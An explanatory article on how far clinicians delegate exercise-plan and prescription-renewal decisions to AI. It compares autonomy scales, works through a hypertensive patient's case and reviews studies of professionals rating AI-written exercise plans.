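# How much decision authority clinicians delegate to AI for exercise and prescription advice

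## What it means to delegate a clinical decision to AI

A clinician delegates a decision by handing a defined choice about a patient's care to someone or something else while keeping some duty to supervise it. Doctors have long delegated to nurses, pharmacists and therapists, and they can now delegate to artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems, many of them built on language models, draft exercise plans and recommend drug doses. In a few places they renew prescriptions or run physiotherapy sessions without a clinician approving each step.

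Exercise and medication are useful for studying delegation because the same patient often needs both, yet the rules around them differ a good deal. Almost anyone may tell a person to go for a walk, while most countries restrict by law who may prescribe medication.

### What a prescription decides

A prescription involves several decisions: whether to start the treatment, how much to give, when to increase or reduce it, whether to continue it and when to stop. A clinician can delegate one of these decisions to AI without delegating the others.

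An exercise prescription is an individual plan that sets the frequency, intensity, time, type, volume and progression of exercise (FITT-VP). Volume is the total dose, the product of frequency, intensity and time. A beginner's plan might ask for a 20-minute walk five days a week, 100 minutes in total, at a pace that leaves enough breath to talk. A progression rule might then add five minutes to each walk every two weeks until the weekly total reaches 150 minutes. Prescribing also involves checking for reasons to delay starting, such as chest pain on exertion, and a careful plan includes stop rules, which list the symptoms that mean the patient should stop exercising.

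A physiotherapist, an exercise physiologist or a doctor usually writes the exercise plan for someone with a medical condition. Healthy people get theirs from a trainer or an app, or write their own. A plan that demands too much too early can strain a joint or cause a fall, while one that demands too little has no benefit. Vigorous exercise also raises the chance of a cardiac event while it lasts, although ACE Fitness' *New ACSM Guidelines*, a summary of advice from the American College of Sports Medicine, describes the absolute risk in healthy people as low and far outweighed by the benefits.

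*Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare* (2026), a narrative review, notes that users may act on personalised exercise advice within minutes. It treats AI advice as a safety matter when the advice sets an individual dose or progression, when it bears on rehabilitation or contraindications (medical reasons to avoid an activity), or when the patient is likely to follow it before a professional has seen it.

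A drug prescription fixes the drug, the dose, how often to take it and for how long. Starting a drug is usually the biggest decision, because it depends on a diagnosis and a judgement that the drug suits the patient. A renewal continues a licensed clinician's earlier prescription without changing the drug or treatment plan. Most of the judgements have already been made, but someone still has to check whether anything has changed. Doctors make most of these decisions, though many jurisdictions let nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others prescribe within limits. The pharmacist who dispenses the drug can query the prescription.

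The familiar prescribing errors are the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a missed allergy and a dangerous combination. A less obvious error in renewals is to keep a patient on a drug for years without a blood test to check its effects. Refusing a renewal can also do harm if the tablets run out and the illness they were controlling returns, so a system that refuses whenever it is in doubt is not necessarily safe.

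### Information, authority and answerability

People who talk about AI "deciding" often run together three things: giving information, holding the authority to decide, and being answerable for the result.

An AI tool that only provides information leaves the decision to someone else. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 16 healthcare professionals a dashboard that summarised a year of synthetic activity, sleep and blood-pressure data and let them ask questions about it in a chat window. The designers deliberately disabled exercise prescriptions and clinical recommendations in the chat, so the tool had no authority over the patient's plan. Such a tool can still cause harm, because a wrong summary can mislead even a careful doctor. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* sorts systems by how severe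 and direct the harm from a mistake would be, and its decision-support tier allows for clinical harm even when a clinician signs off.

Decision authority is the right to decide what the patient should do or take, which is separate from carrying out the decision. An AI that picks a dose has this authority even if a nurse gives the injection, while an infusion pump that delivers the rate a doctor typed in has no authority over the dose.

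Being answerable for a decision means having to explain it afterwards to the patient, an employer, a licensing board or a court, and bear the consequences. A hospital can transfer authority to software by changing a setting, but a person or organisation must still answer for the decision, because software cannot lose a licence or pay damages. Who that is depends on local law, and *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) finds that existing governance frameworks do not clearly settle the question.

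An AI system's ability to make a clinical decision is separate from its permission to make it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is about business software at ExxonMobil, but its central comparison also applies to medicine. A person may be fully capable of doing a task alone and still need approval first, as junior doctors do in hospitals. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) likewise treats autonomy as something developers choose, separately from how capable the agent is. An excellent score on a medical exam is therefore evidence of ability, but it doesn't settle what the system should be free to do.

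Clinics shared decision authority long before AI. Under a refill protocol, a doctor or clinic writes down the conditions for renewing a drug (such as a visit within the past year and a recent blood test), and a nurse or pharmacist renews it for any patient who meets them. Other patients go back to the prescriber. A standing order can also cover new treatment. For example, a doctor can sign an order that lets nurses vaccinate any adult who meets the criteria without consulting the doctor about each patient. In both arrangements, the doctor makes much of the decision in advance by setting the rule and usually remains responsible for it, while the staff member is responsible for applying it correctly.

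An AI that checks the same written conditions does something similar to what the nurse does. But the nurse also holds a licence and may notice problems the protocol doesn't cover, such as a patient sounding breathless on a call about a refill. Once a language model weighs cases itself, the clinic no longer has a rule it can read and approve in advance.

### A working scale of five steps

How much authority a clinician has handed over depends largely on when, if ever, a human looks at the decision. The five steps below are a working scale for comparing cases, and no professional body has adopted it.

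1. Information only: the AI shows data, summaries or risk estimates, and the clinician makes the decision.
2. Approval before action: the AI drafts a decision, and nothing happens until a clinician accepts it.
3. Action unless vetoed: the AI's decision takes effect unless a clinician objects, usually within a set time. Some authors call this conditional autonomy.
4. Review afterwards: the AI's decision takes effect at once, and a clinician checks it later.
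5. Action with escalation only: the AI decides alone within set limits and passes a case to a clinician (escalation) only when its own rules require it.

The main change comes between approval and veto, because it affects what happens when a doctor doesn't respond. If a busy doctor ignores a draft that needs approval, the patient waits, but if the decision takes effect unless the doctor vetoes it, the patient gets a treatment the doctor hasn't examined.

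A doctor who approves an AI's plans without reading them has authority over the decision in name only. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, a much-used engineering psychology paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) stress that automation changes people's work and doesn't simply reduce it. Checking a finished plan is a different task from writing one, and it invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. How willing clinicians are to move along the scale also depends on their professional role.

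The danger of delegating a decision depends on what the AI is deciding and whether anyone can undo it, so a higher step is not always more dangerous. Zheng and colleagues make reversibility one of their main tests. In their examples, a programmer can roll back an AI's change to stored code, but nobody can roll back a command to a running chemical process. Clinical decisions mostly fall somewhere in between, as when a doctor can cancel next week's tablets but not the ones the patient has already swallowed.

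### One patient at each step

A 62-year-old woman with high blood pressure has decided to start walking for exercise. She takes an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood pressure drug, and her tablets run out in ten days. ACE inhibitors can raise potassium and affect the kidneys, so a prescriber will want a reasonably recent blood test. The prescriber will also ask about new medicines and any swelling of the face or lips, which is a rare but serious reaction to the drug.

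When the AI only provides information, it gathers the patient's home blood-pressure readings, her daily step count and the date of her last blood test. It might flag that the test is 14 months old. Her doctor reads this, writes the walking plan and decides whether to renew her prescription.

When the doctor must approve before the AI acts, the AI drafts the exercise plan described earlier (20 minutes, five days a week, slowly rising) and a 90-day prescription renewal at the same dose. The doctor can accept, edit or reject either draft. If the doctor is on leave and nobody covers, the patient gets no plan and runs out of tablets after ten days.

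Under "action unless vetoed", the walking plan and the prescription both go out at five o'clock the next afternoon unless the doctor steps in. If the patient mentioned in a message last month that her chest feels tight on the stairs, a doctor who remembers that will stop the walking plan and want to see her. But if the doctor doesn't open the inbox, the plan will go out anyway.

If the doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, the renewal goes to the pharmacy and the exercise plan goes to the patient's phone straight away. The doctor looks at both on Friday. By then the patient has taken a few more of the tablets she has taken for years, and the late check has probably done her little harm. But she has also gone on three walks with a tight chest. In her case, the prescription is safer to review late than the exercise plan, even though the law regulates prescriptions more strictly.

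With escalation only, the AI renews the drug as long as her blood pressure stays in range, her blood test is up to date and she reports no new symptoms or medicines. It lengthens her walks when she completes them without trouble. Her doctor may never see the case, so her safety depends on the limits and on whether the system asks about chest symptoms.

*Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare* describes a similar case, an older adult with hypertension whose resting blood pressure is too high on a training day. It says a safe service would offer a gentler session, explain that the change is due to cardiovascular risk, and refer the person to a clinician if warning symptoms appear. The review also suggests that services decide in advance which recommendations can be sent without review, which need a professional to confirm them, and which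 trigger escalation. These proposals are sensible, but nobody has yet tested them prospectively.

The two treatments also interact. If the walking works, her blood pressure may fall enough that she needs a lower dose. An AI that is only allowed to renew the prescription cannot make that change, so its rules must require it to call the doctor when her blood pressure falls that far.

### Published scales and what their labels hide

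Medicine has no single agreed scale of autonomy. Parasuraman and colleagues, building on a 1978 scale by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, list ten levels of automation in general, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. The middle levels match the working scale well. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting, and at level 7 it acts and then reports to the human.

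The American Medical Association (AMA) has a scale with a narrower purpose. The AMA maintains the codes that American clinicians use to report their services to payers, and its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts AI software for those codes by what the software produces. Assistive software presents clinically relevant data. Augmentative software derives something new from the data, such as a risk score. Autonomous software reaches its own conclusion, and the AMA divides it into three levels by whether a physician must accept the recommendation, can block it, or oversees actions the software has already begun. The scale is in use, and the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* counts 43 codes so far, some of them for insulin dosing.

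Researchers have also proposed several scales for medical agents, which are AI systems that plan and take a series of steps. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) use three levels. At the top level, AI handles a whole clinical workflow and humans step in only by exception. They judge that no current system fully reaches this level. A narrow service, such as one that only renews prescriptions, could also involve humans only by exception, but it would fall far short of the top level because it doesn't cover a whole workflow. In *BehaviorSFT*, Kim, Hu and colleagues (2025) use six levels. Their example of the second-highest is an AI that adjusts a drug dose within set limits, with the clinician as a fallback.

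| Working scale | Parasuraman and colleagues | AMA | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Levels 2–4 | Assistive, augmentative | Assisted |
| Approval before action | Level 5 | Autonomous, Level I | Assisted or cooperative |
| Action unless vetoed | Level 6 | Autonomous, Level II | No clear match |
| Review afterwards | Level 7 | Autonomous, Level III | No clear match |
| Action with escalation only | Nearest is level 9 (informs the human if it sees fit) | No separate level | Fully autonomous |

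The levels match only approximately. Zhu and colleagues' levels go from a clinician reviewing outputs before action to a clinician being told only about exceptions, with no level for a veto or a later check. The AMA has levels for both, but no separate level for a system that refers cases to a clinician only when its rules require it.

Sources also use different terms for similar degrees of autonomy. The AMA can class software as "autonomous" even if a physician must accept its every recommendation, while Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, calls much the same arrangement "advisory". Level 3 means full autonomy for Zhu and colleagues, but in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) it means an AI working alongside humans. On Shujaat's scale, which has not been empirically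 validated, it is the first level at which an AI acts within bounds set by a clinician. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study in which one participant said "We don't like autonomy here," found that healthcare AI marketed as "agentic" mostly provides tightly bounded assistance.

Even a well-defined autonomy label can hide differences between tasks if it covers a whole product. A rehabilitation system may be allowed to make an exercise harder but have no authority over medication. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, describe robots that adapt exercises to the patient during a session while therapists keep control of the therapy plan. They recommend assigning autonomy task by task, and reporting separately what the machine can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves the work, overrides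 it and is accountable for it. Shujaat also classifies tasks rather than devices.

Trial records suggest that the tasks delegated to AI have been narrow. In *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, Rokach (2026) found 8,532 registered AI trials and classed 184, about 2 per cent, as testing systems that can change treatment without a human reviewing each decision. Of those, 125 concerned blood-sugar control, mostly devices that measure glucose continuously and adjust insulin to match. The counts are approximate because a language model did much of the sorting from registry entries. Rokach links the pattern to the steady signal that glucose provides. A walking plan provides no such signal, and neither does a blood-pressure tablet taken at home by a patient who only occasionally uses a cuff to check its effect.

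A useful description of the 62-year-old's AI would be a short list of what it may and may not do. It may add up to five minutes to each walk every fortnight without asking. It may renew her ACE inhibitor at the current dose unless her doctor objects within a day. It may not start a drug, change a dose, or let her keep walking after she reports chest pain.

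## Cardiac prevention staff and the exercise plan: acceptance depends on role

The contents of such a list may also depend on who supervises the AI. An exercise physiologist regularly writes walking plans and can check one line by line, while a general practitioner (GP) may never have written one. Pakianathan and colleagues had cardiac prevention staff try a dashboard with AI summaries of patients' health data, then interviewed them. From the interviews, they concluded that an AI's autonomy should differ between generalists and specialists.

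### Six invented patients

All 16 participants specialised in cardiovascular rehabilitation and physical activity counselling. They had nine years' experience on average, and none was older than 42. Most already worked with data from wearables, and two had used generative AI to help with exercise prescriptions.

Each participant reviewed six fictional patients, whose cardiovascular risk ranged from moderate to very high. The dashboard showed charts with AI-written summaries for three of the patients and charts alone for the other three. The participant also received a ready-made exercise plan for each patient and spent five to seven minutes tailoring it to them.

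The participants edited plans that ChatGPT had drafted and health professionals had refined in a pilot session. The researchers asked the participants only how confident they felt about the result and didn't score the finished plans, so the study can't show whether the edits improved them.

| Measure | With AI summaries | Charts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (out of 100, lower is easier) | 24.5 | 27.4 |
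| Usability (out of 100) | 90.6 | 85.9 |
| Confidence in the finished plan (1 to 5) | 4.38 | 4.27 |
| Trust in the summary (1 to 5) | 4.27 | Not applicable |

The summaries made little measurable difference. Workload fell by 2.9 points (the paper's text gives 3.9, which doesn't match its own averages), and neither the workload nor the usability difference was statistically significant. Confidence barely changed. Sixteen people are too few to detect a small effect, and the sessions had no strict time limit, which may have hidden any time saved. In the interviews, 15 of the 16 still called the summaries valuable for coping with so much data.

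Participants who trusted a summary more also felt more confident in the plan they produced, with a correlation of 0.46 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Pakianathan and colleagues take this as a sign that people relied on the summaries more as their trust grew. That is plausible, but they didn't measure reliance directly, and some participants may have rated everything highly.

The summaries that participants trusted were not always accurate. When the researchers later regenerated summaries and compared the averages in them with the underlying data, the mean error was about 4 per cent. The error was above 10 per cent for minutes of moderate and vigorous activity, which matter a great deal to an exercise plan, although a few large errors account for most of that. One participant noticed that a summary had put a patient in the wrong blood-pressure category. Another said that with the chat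 tool they might skip the raw data altogether.

### Where the participants drew the line

After the six reviews, participants spent about 15 minutes questioning the chat tool about one patient's data. The researchers had barred the tool from prescribing exercise, so nobody delegated a treatment decision to it. The participants' views on delegation come from the closing interviews, in which they imagined a future system. The interview script had one question about getting recommendations from the tool and none about levels of autonomy.

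Several participants said AI could offer activity tips but should not prescribe exercise, because a prescription requires patient screening and specialist knowledge. Two thought that sports scientists should use AI mainly for supporting tasks, since writing the exercise plan is their own skill. Those tasks include writing a summary for the patient to take home and giving lifestyle advice that fits the patient's job, such as walking during phone calls.

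Some participants wanted to keep AI away from the exercise plan, but one wanted to ask the tool to redo a programme when a patient took up weekly football, or to add two high-intensity days.

Two participants thought doctors with less training in exercise would benefit more from the tool. One said it made little difference to someone who could already read the charts but would be very good for GPs. Pakianathan and colleagues say cardiologists would benefit too, and that GPs and cardiologists should both use such help with discretion.

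People who defend their own core skill while recommending AI to colleagues who lack that skill could be protecting their jobs, but they could also be right about who needs help. The study can't settle this because it recruited only specialists and therefore lacks generalists' own views.

Pakianathan and colleagues therefore propose, as a direction for research, that medico-legal standards should set configurable levels of AI autonomy for generalists and specialists. AI would assist specialists without replacing them, and specialists would keep control of the exercise prescription. They don't specify what the levels would be.

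### What other exercise professionals say and do

Physiotherapists in Italy similarly found chatbots less useful for planning treatment than for creating exercise material. Deodato, Sabot and colleagues surveyed 415 of them in 2024 for *Knowledge, use and perceptions of artificial intelligence Chatbots among Italian physiotherapists* (2025). While 62 per cent rated chatbots very or extremely useful for creating online home-exercise content, only 22 per cent said the same of treatment planning, and 45 per cent thought chatbots of little or no use for it. Two-thirds had never used one in clinical practice. Only 15 per cent of the professional association's members replied, so the respondents may not be typical.

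In the United States, some clinicians already use AI to plan treatment. Clancy, Pletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptance and Use of Generative AI in Clinical Rehabilitation*, surveyed 264 rehabilitation professionals in spring 2025 and found that 42 per cent used generative AI in their clinical work. In written answers, 80 of 136 users described using it for patient care and 75 for administrative tasks, although according to the paper's summary, administrative tasks are the main use. Treatment planning was the most common patient-care use, with 37 users. About half the sample were occupational therapists, so many of these treatment plans were probably not exercise plans. Only two clinical exercise physiologists took part, and neither used AI.

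Profession may matter less than the workplace. In the same survey, similar shares of occupational therapists (43 per cent) and physical therapists (41 per cent) used generative AI. But after adjusting for factors such as age and experience, the odds of using it were about six times higher among respondents who said peers they respected used it. This doesn't prove that colleagues persuade one another, since people who use AI may also be more likely to notice others using it.

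Age is also a poor guide to who will accept AI. Some of the cardiac prevention staff, all fairly young, expected older colleagues to resist it, but Deodato and colleagues found that older and more experienced Italian physiotherapists used chatbots more often.

*Facilitators and Barriers of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Rehabilitation* (Alsobhi, Sachdev and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 236 physical therapists. Three-quarters thought AI would be useful for setting treatment goals, although nearly two-thirds had no AI at work. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Rehabilitation* (2025) surveyed 430 mostly young providers in Saudi Arabia, of whom 79 per cent expected AI to play an important role in their profession and 30 per cent saw it as a threat. More worryingly, 46 per cent agreed that AI has no limitations, a belief that makes them unlikely to check an AI draft carefully.

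### Whether generalists want the help

The cardiac specialists assumed that doctors with less exercise training would welcome AI help, but the evidence from those doctors is mixed. Jayasekera, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare provider perspectives on a clinical decision tool*, showed 177 American professionals a paper mock-up of a tool for planning exercise with breast cancer survivors. The tool used a mathematical simulation, not generative AI. For a 55-year-old woman with early-stage cancer, for example, it might show a ten-year survival rate of 86 per cent with minimal exercise and 91 per cent if she met the aerobic exercise guidelines. Her clinician could use those figures and her circumstances to discuss and set a plan.

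| Group | Know how to counsel patients on exercise | Find the tool useful |
|---|---|---|
| Breast oncologists and primary care physicians | 56% | 72% |
| Exercise specialists and physical or occupational therapists | 87% | 78% |
| Nurses, physician assistants, patient navigators and social workers | 33% | 93% |

The physicians knew less about exercise counselling than the specialists but were no keener on the tool, as the six-point gap in the last column is well within the margin of error. The third group, however, knew least and liked the tool most, which fits the cardiac specialists' assumption. If role-based autonomy is meant for people who lack training and want help, it should probably cover nurses as well as doctors.

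European GPs seem lukewarm about AI and decision support. *The Impact of Digitalization on European General Practice* (2026), a systematic review, found only seven studies on these tools. GPs mostly rated the tools useful in six of them, but none of the seven showed a clear intention to use them. The review also cites wider research in which clinicians worry about responsibility and over-reliance. The title of *A tool to support, not replace* (Goodman, Cashin and colleagues, 2025), a study of GPs, patients and digital tools for back pain, expresses a similar attitude.

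### What patients get without a draft

Without AI, many patients who see a generalist get no exercise plan. Kurt and Döner Güner (2026), in *Determination of the association between the levels of physical activity*, surveyed 221 family doctors in the Turkish province of Hatay in 2021 and 2022. Only 10 per cent often prescribed exercise, and 9 per cent felt competent to do so. About 65 per cent did not tell patients how to progress, so those who started exercising might not know when to do more.

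The figures are a little better in the United States, where about half of patients with cardiovascular risk factors say a health professional has advised them to exercise (Wright, Panza and colleagues, 2026, *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Novel Algorithm for Physicians*). The usual advice is to walk.

Doctors who give exercise advice often get the amount wrong. *How can physical activity promotion be optimised in general practice* (2025), a literature review, includes a 2012 survey of 254 French GPs in which 94 per cent said they frequently prescribed physical activity for obesity, but only a minority recommended an amount in line with guidelines. The review also covers interviews in Spain, where GPs said they would rather leave the job to nurses, but the nurses felt they lacked the training.

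The usual alternative to an AI draft in a GP's clinic is therefore "try to walk more", or no exercise advice at all. For a healthy but inactive patient, a draft that sets out how many days to exercise, at what pace and how quickly to build up sensibly would probably be an improvement, even if an exercise physiologist could write a better one. The GP could refer the patient to a specialist instead, but only 40 per cent of the physicians in Jayasekera and colleagues' survey said they knew which patients to refer to a supervised programme.

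Specialists' prescriptions aren't a fixed standard either. In *Do clinicians prescribe exercise according to clinical guidelines* (2018), 53 cardiovascular rehabilitation clinicians from nine European countries wrote exercise prescriptions for the same five patients. Their prescriptions varied widely and departed from the guidelines.

### Checking a plan one could not have written

AI drafts can be hard for generalists to check, because checking a plan takes much the same knowledge as writing one. If an AI sets a target heart rate from the patient's age, and the patient takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, the patient may push far too hard trying to reach the target. An exercise physiologist would know to look for this, but a busy GP might read the draft as a helpful handout and pass it on.

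A GP who can't judge an exercise plan has little more control over it than one who approves it unread, so it matters a lot whether the proposed settings give generalists a more or less autonomous AI. If they get a more autonomous one because they need more help, the AI has the most freedom where clinicians are least able to check its work. If they get a less autonomous one and a specialist must approve each draft, the patient still has to wait for the specialist.

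Clinicians tend to believe they would notice AI mistakes. In the survey by Clancy and colleagues, 84 per cent of generative AI users said they could recognise inaccurate output most or all of the time, compared with 58 per cent of non-users. Only 45 per cent of the users thought the output was accurate most or all of the time. Many of them therefore expect errors and trust themselves to catch them, and 92 per cent accept full responsibility for accuracy. The survey relied on self-ratings and didn't test anyone's ability to find an error.

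Some indirect evidence comes from *The Role of Artificial Intelligence and Professional Expertise in Adapted Physical Activity*, in which 135 professionals rated exercise plans for orthopaedic patients without knowing who wrote them. They rated experts' plans highest, plans by novices using AI second, and plans from AI alone lowest. The novices apparently improved on what the AI produced alone, but the comparison didn't include novices working without AI, so it can't show how much the AI helped them.

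A reviewer can also make a good draft worse. In *GPT-4 outperforms junior expert physical therapists in sports medicine rehabilitation*, by Hamrin Senorski, Piussi and colleagues (2026), the AI did better than the kind of person who might check its work. The experts who rated AI-written plans in *AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions for At-Risk Populations* barely agreed with one another, so it is not always clear what counts as an error.

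A direct test would put deliberate errors into draft exercise plans and count how many each profession caught. No such test seems to have appeared yet, so the claim that generalists would miss more errors is reasonable but unproven.

Generalists might be better at catching some errors. The 62-year-old woman's GP may remember her message about a tight chest on the stairs, while a physiotherapist who has just met her would have to ask. But the physiotherapist is more likely to notice that a plan gets harder too quickly for a sore knee. A legal standard that sorts users into generalists and specialists would not account for these differences in knowledge.

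One of the cardiac prevention staff worried that AI could make sports scientists "a little bit lazier", and another feared people "trusting a hundred percent and not thinking about it". Specialists who stop writing plans may also gradually lose the skill that makes them good reviewers. That supports letting them keep writing the plans and delegate the tasks around them, as two of the participants wanted.

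### Sorting by patient as well as by role

The patient's risk seems at least as good a basis as the clinician's role for deciding how much autonomy to give the AI. A GP could send an AI-drafted walking plan to a low-risk patient after a short check, because a mediocre plan would do little harm and the alternative is often no plan. A draft for someone with heart disease or new symptoms would go to a specialist, whoever had asked for it. The clinician's role would still matter, because a specialist could adjust plans that a generalist would have to refer. The weakness of this approach is that a patient wrongly classed as low-risk would get the lightest check.

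P3-EX, an algorithm that Wright and colleagues are testing, does part of this sorting. The doctor enters the patient's activity level, symptoms and any heart, metabolic or kidney disease, and the software determines whether the patient needs medical clearance before exercising. It then scores the patient's weight, blood pressure, blood fats and blood sugar, and produces an exercise plan aimed at whichever poses the greatest risk. If two are tied, the doctor chooses which to prioritise. The algorithm follows published guidelines, so a clinic can read its rules in advance.

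The trial was due to start in January 2026 with 24 physicians who don't write exercise prescriptions. Each will give one patient a P3-EX plan and another a standard handout on the national activity guidelines, and the patients will exercise for 12 weeks. Results are due in 2027. The main outcome is how usable the physicians and patients find each method, so the trial should show whether generalists will accept a draft, but not whether they can spot a bad one. Research staff will also check on the patients every week, which an ordinary clinic could rarely do.

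## AI-written exercise plans judged by professionals

In several studies published in 2026, professionals scored AI-written exercise plans and mostly found them decent. Raters who could compare them with an expert's plans preferred the expert's. But professionals scoring the same plan sometimes disagreed sharply, and a clinician's check on an AI's plan is less useful when other professionals don't share that clinician's idea of a good plan.

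### An expert, a novice and GPT-5

The study with the most raters is *The Role of Artificial Intelligence and Professional Expertise in Adapted Physical Activity*, the blind comparison in which experts ranked first and AI alone ranked last. Adapted physical activity is exercise tailored to people with an illness, injury or disability. The researchers took five real prescriptions from an orthopaedic doctor, each for a long-term programme of postural exercise. A kinesiologist (a specialist in human movement) with a doctorate and more than ten years' experience wrote a one-month plan for each patient. A second kinesiologist, with less than two years' experience, did the same using OpenAI's GPT-5, and GPT-5 also wrote a plan for each patient on its own.

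The 135 raters were 73 doctors (17 of them still in training), 47 kinesiologists and 15 physiotherapists. Each rater read all three plans for one condition in random order and scored them from 1 to 5 on tailoring, effectiveness, clarity, progression and safety. The raters didn't know that AI was involved.

| Patient's condition | Expert | Novice with GPT-5 | GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis | 4.35 | 3.96 | 3.38 |
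| Low back pain | 4.67 | 4.35 | 3.73 |
| Osteoporosis | 4.58 | 4.02 | 3.78 |
| High risk of falls | 4.54 | 4.36 | 3.88 |
| Osteoarthritis of the leg | 4.42 | 4.04 | 3.48 |

For all five conditions, the expert's plans scored highest, followed by those of the novice with AI and then those of GPT-5 alone. Their average scores were 4.51, 4.15 and 3.65, respectively. The expert's lead over GPT-5 was statistically significant for every condition, but the expert's lead over the novice was not significant for scoliosis or falls, and the novice's lead over GPT-5 was not significant for osteoporosis. GPT-5's plans scored above the middle of the scale.

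GPT-5 came closest to the expert on fall prevention, perhaps because those programmes are highly standardised, as the researchers suggest. The novice's fall-prevention plan scored slightly higher than the expert's for effectiveness. GPT-5 did much worse on osteoarthritis, where raters gave it 3.52 for safety and the expert 4.64.

All three plan writers worked from the same written prompt, so they had the same information about the patient. The prompt fixed the frequency and time at two 60-minute sessions a week. It also asked for exercises, sets, repetitions and progression criteria, but didn't mention safety or contraindications. An experienced kinesiologist considers those without being asked, while a language model's answer depends more on what the prompt asks for.

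A different prompt might well have raised GPT-5's safety scores. In *Evaluation of AI-generated exercise prescriptions for diverse cardiac conditions in rehabilitation*, Perrero, Gardalini and colleagues (2026) told DeepSeek-V3 to "prioritize safety above all else" when it wrote plans for five fictional heart patients. Two cardiac rehabilitation specialists gave four of the plans full marks for safety and the fifth 4.8. This is only weak evidence, because the patients and raters differed from those in the GPT-5 study and there were no human plans for comparison. GPT-5 also had only one attempt at each plan, whereas a clinician using it could ask for changes.

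The scores measure how good the plans looked to readers. No patient did the exercises, so nobody knows whether a lead of 0.86 points would mean less pain or fewer falls. One person wrote all the expert plans and another wrote all the novice plans, so the gap between expert and novice scores may partly reflect individual differences between the two writers.

### Three experts who could not agree

With about 27 raters per condition, one unusual opinion barely changes the average. But a clinic usually has one reviewer for each plan, so it matters how much individual experts differ.

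*AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions for At-Risk Populations* evaluated plans that Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote for three invented patients: a 55-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and obesity, a 70-year-old woman with knee osteoarthritis and a previous fall, and a 60-year-old man recovering from colon cancer surgery. Gemini wrote 15 plans for each patient. Three experts with doctorates in sports medicine or clinical exercise science scored all 45 plans from 1 to 5 on ten items. They knew that an AI had written the plans, and they had met briefly beforehand to agree on what the items meant.

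The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the plans, as opposed to differences between raters and random noise. For an average of three raters, it is roughly:

ICC = variation between plans ÷ (variation between plans + one third of the variation from raters and noise)

An ICC of 1 means the raters agree perfectly, and an ICC near 0 means they agree about as much as they would by chance. By a common guideline, values below 0.5 are poor and values from 0.75 to 0.9 are good.

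The ICC for the average of the three experts' ratings was 0.139. An average is more reliable than one expert's ratings, and the standard conversion formula gives an ICC of about 0.05 for a single expert. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.350 to 0.482 for the average, but even the upper limit converts to only about 0.24 for one expert.

The researchers explain the low figure partly by the second expert's stricter marking. That isn't the whole story, because the same expert was sometimes the most generous. These are the average scores for plans that Gemini wrote from the most detailed of three prompts:

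| Patient | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes and obesity | 3.78 | 4.34 | 3.62 |
| Knee osteoarthritis and a past fall | 4.20 | 2.96 | 4.12 |
| Recovery from colon cancer surgery | 3.60 | 2.86 | 3.24 |

A clinic could correct for a reviewer who always marks half a point low, but not so easily for one who likes different plans.

Each expert's scores were nevertheless consistent across the ten items. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a rater's scores on different items move together, was above 0.92 for all three experts (the maximum is 1). The researchers take this to mean that each expert applied a stable personal standard. It could also mean that an expert who liked a plan overall gave it high marks for everything. Having the experts score the same plans again a month later would better test whether their standards were stable.

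The experts' written comments help explain the split. Some gave priority to strictly observing contraindications, while others cared more about whether the patient could realistically do the plan and whether it got harder over time. A cautious reviewer might reasonably want the 70-year-old woman to do seated exercises until her knee settles, so that the exercise doesn't cause a fall. Another might reasonably object that she has already fallen once and needs stronger legs soon to avoid falling again.

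The three raters agreed poorly, even on items that sound easy to check. The ICC was 0.201 for safety and −0.358 for alignment with guidelines. A negative value means less agreement than chance would produce, though with so few raters it may be a fluke.

Agreement may have been low partly because the plans were too similar. If 45 plans from one model are all fairly good, they differ little in quality, and most of the variation in scores comes from small differences in the experts' taste. Cali, Yorukoglu and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT-generated rehabilitation programs in sports physiotherapy*, found much better agreement when quality varied more. Two physiotherapists scored five ChatGPT-4.1 plans for sports injuries, with a single-rater ICC of 0.84. Both gave full marks to a plan for a healed collarbone fracture and low marks to one for a patient eight weeks after knee ligament surgery.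 In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Generating Physical Exercise Rehabilitation Programs*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a moderate ICC of 0.68 among five raters for older models' plans, which ranged from poor to excellent.

Experts can probably tell a very bad exercise plan from a very good one, but they are much less reliable at ranking plans in between. As models improve, more of the drafts reviewers see may fall in that middle range.

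### The same patient, 20 times

The AI's output also varies, which makes the reviewer's job harder. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (Lee, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on six patients, including the three from the Gemini study and two healthy adults. Each model received the same prompt 20 times for each patient, which made 360 plans in all. Lee set the models' temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to zero, so in theory a model should give the same answer every time.

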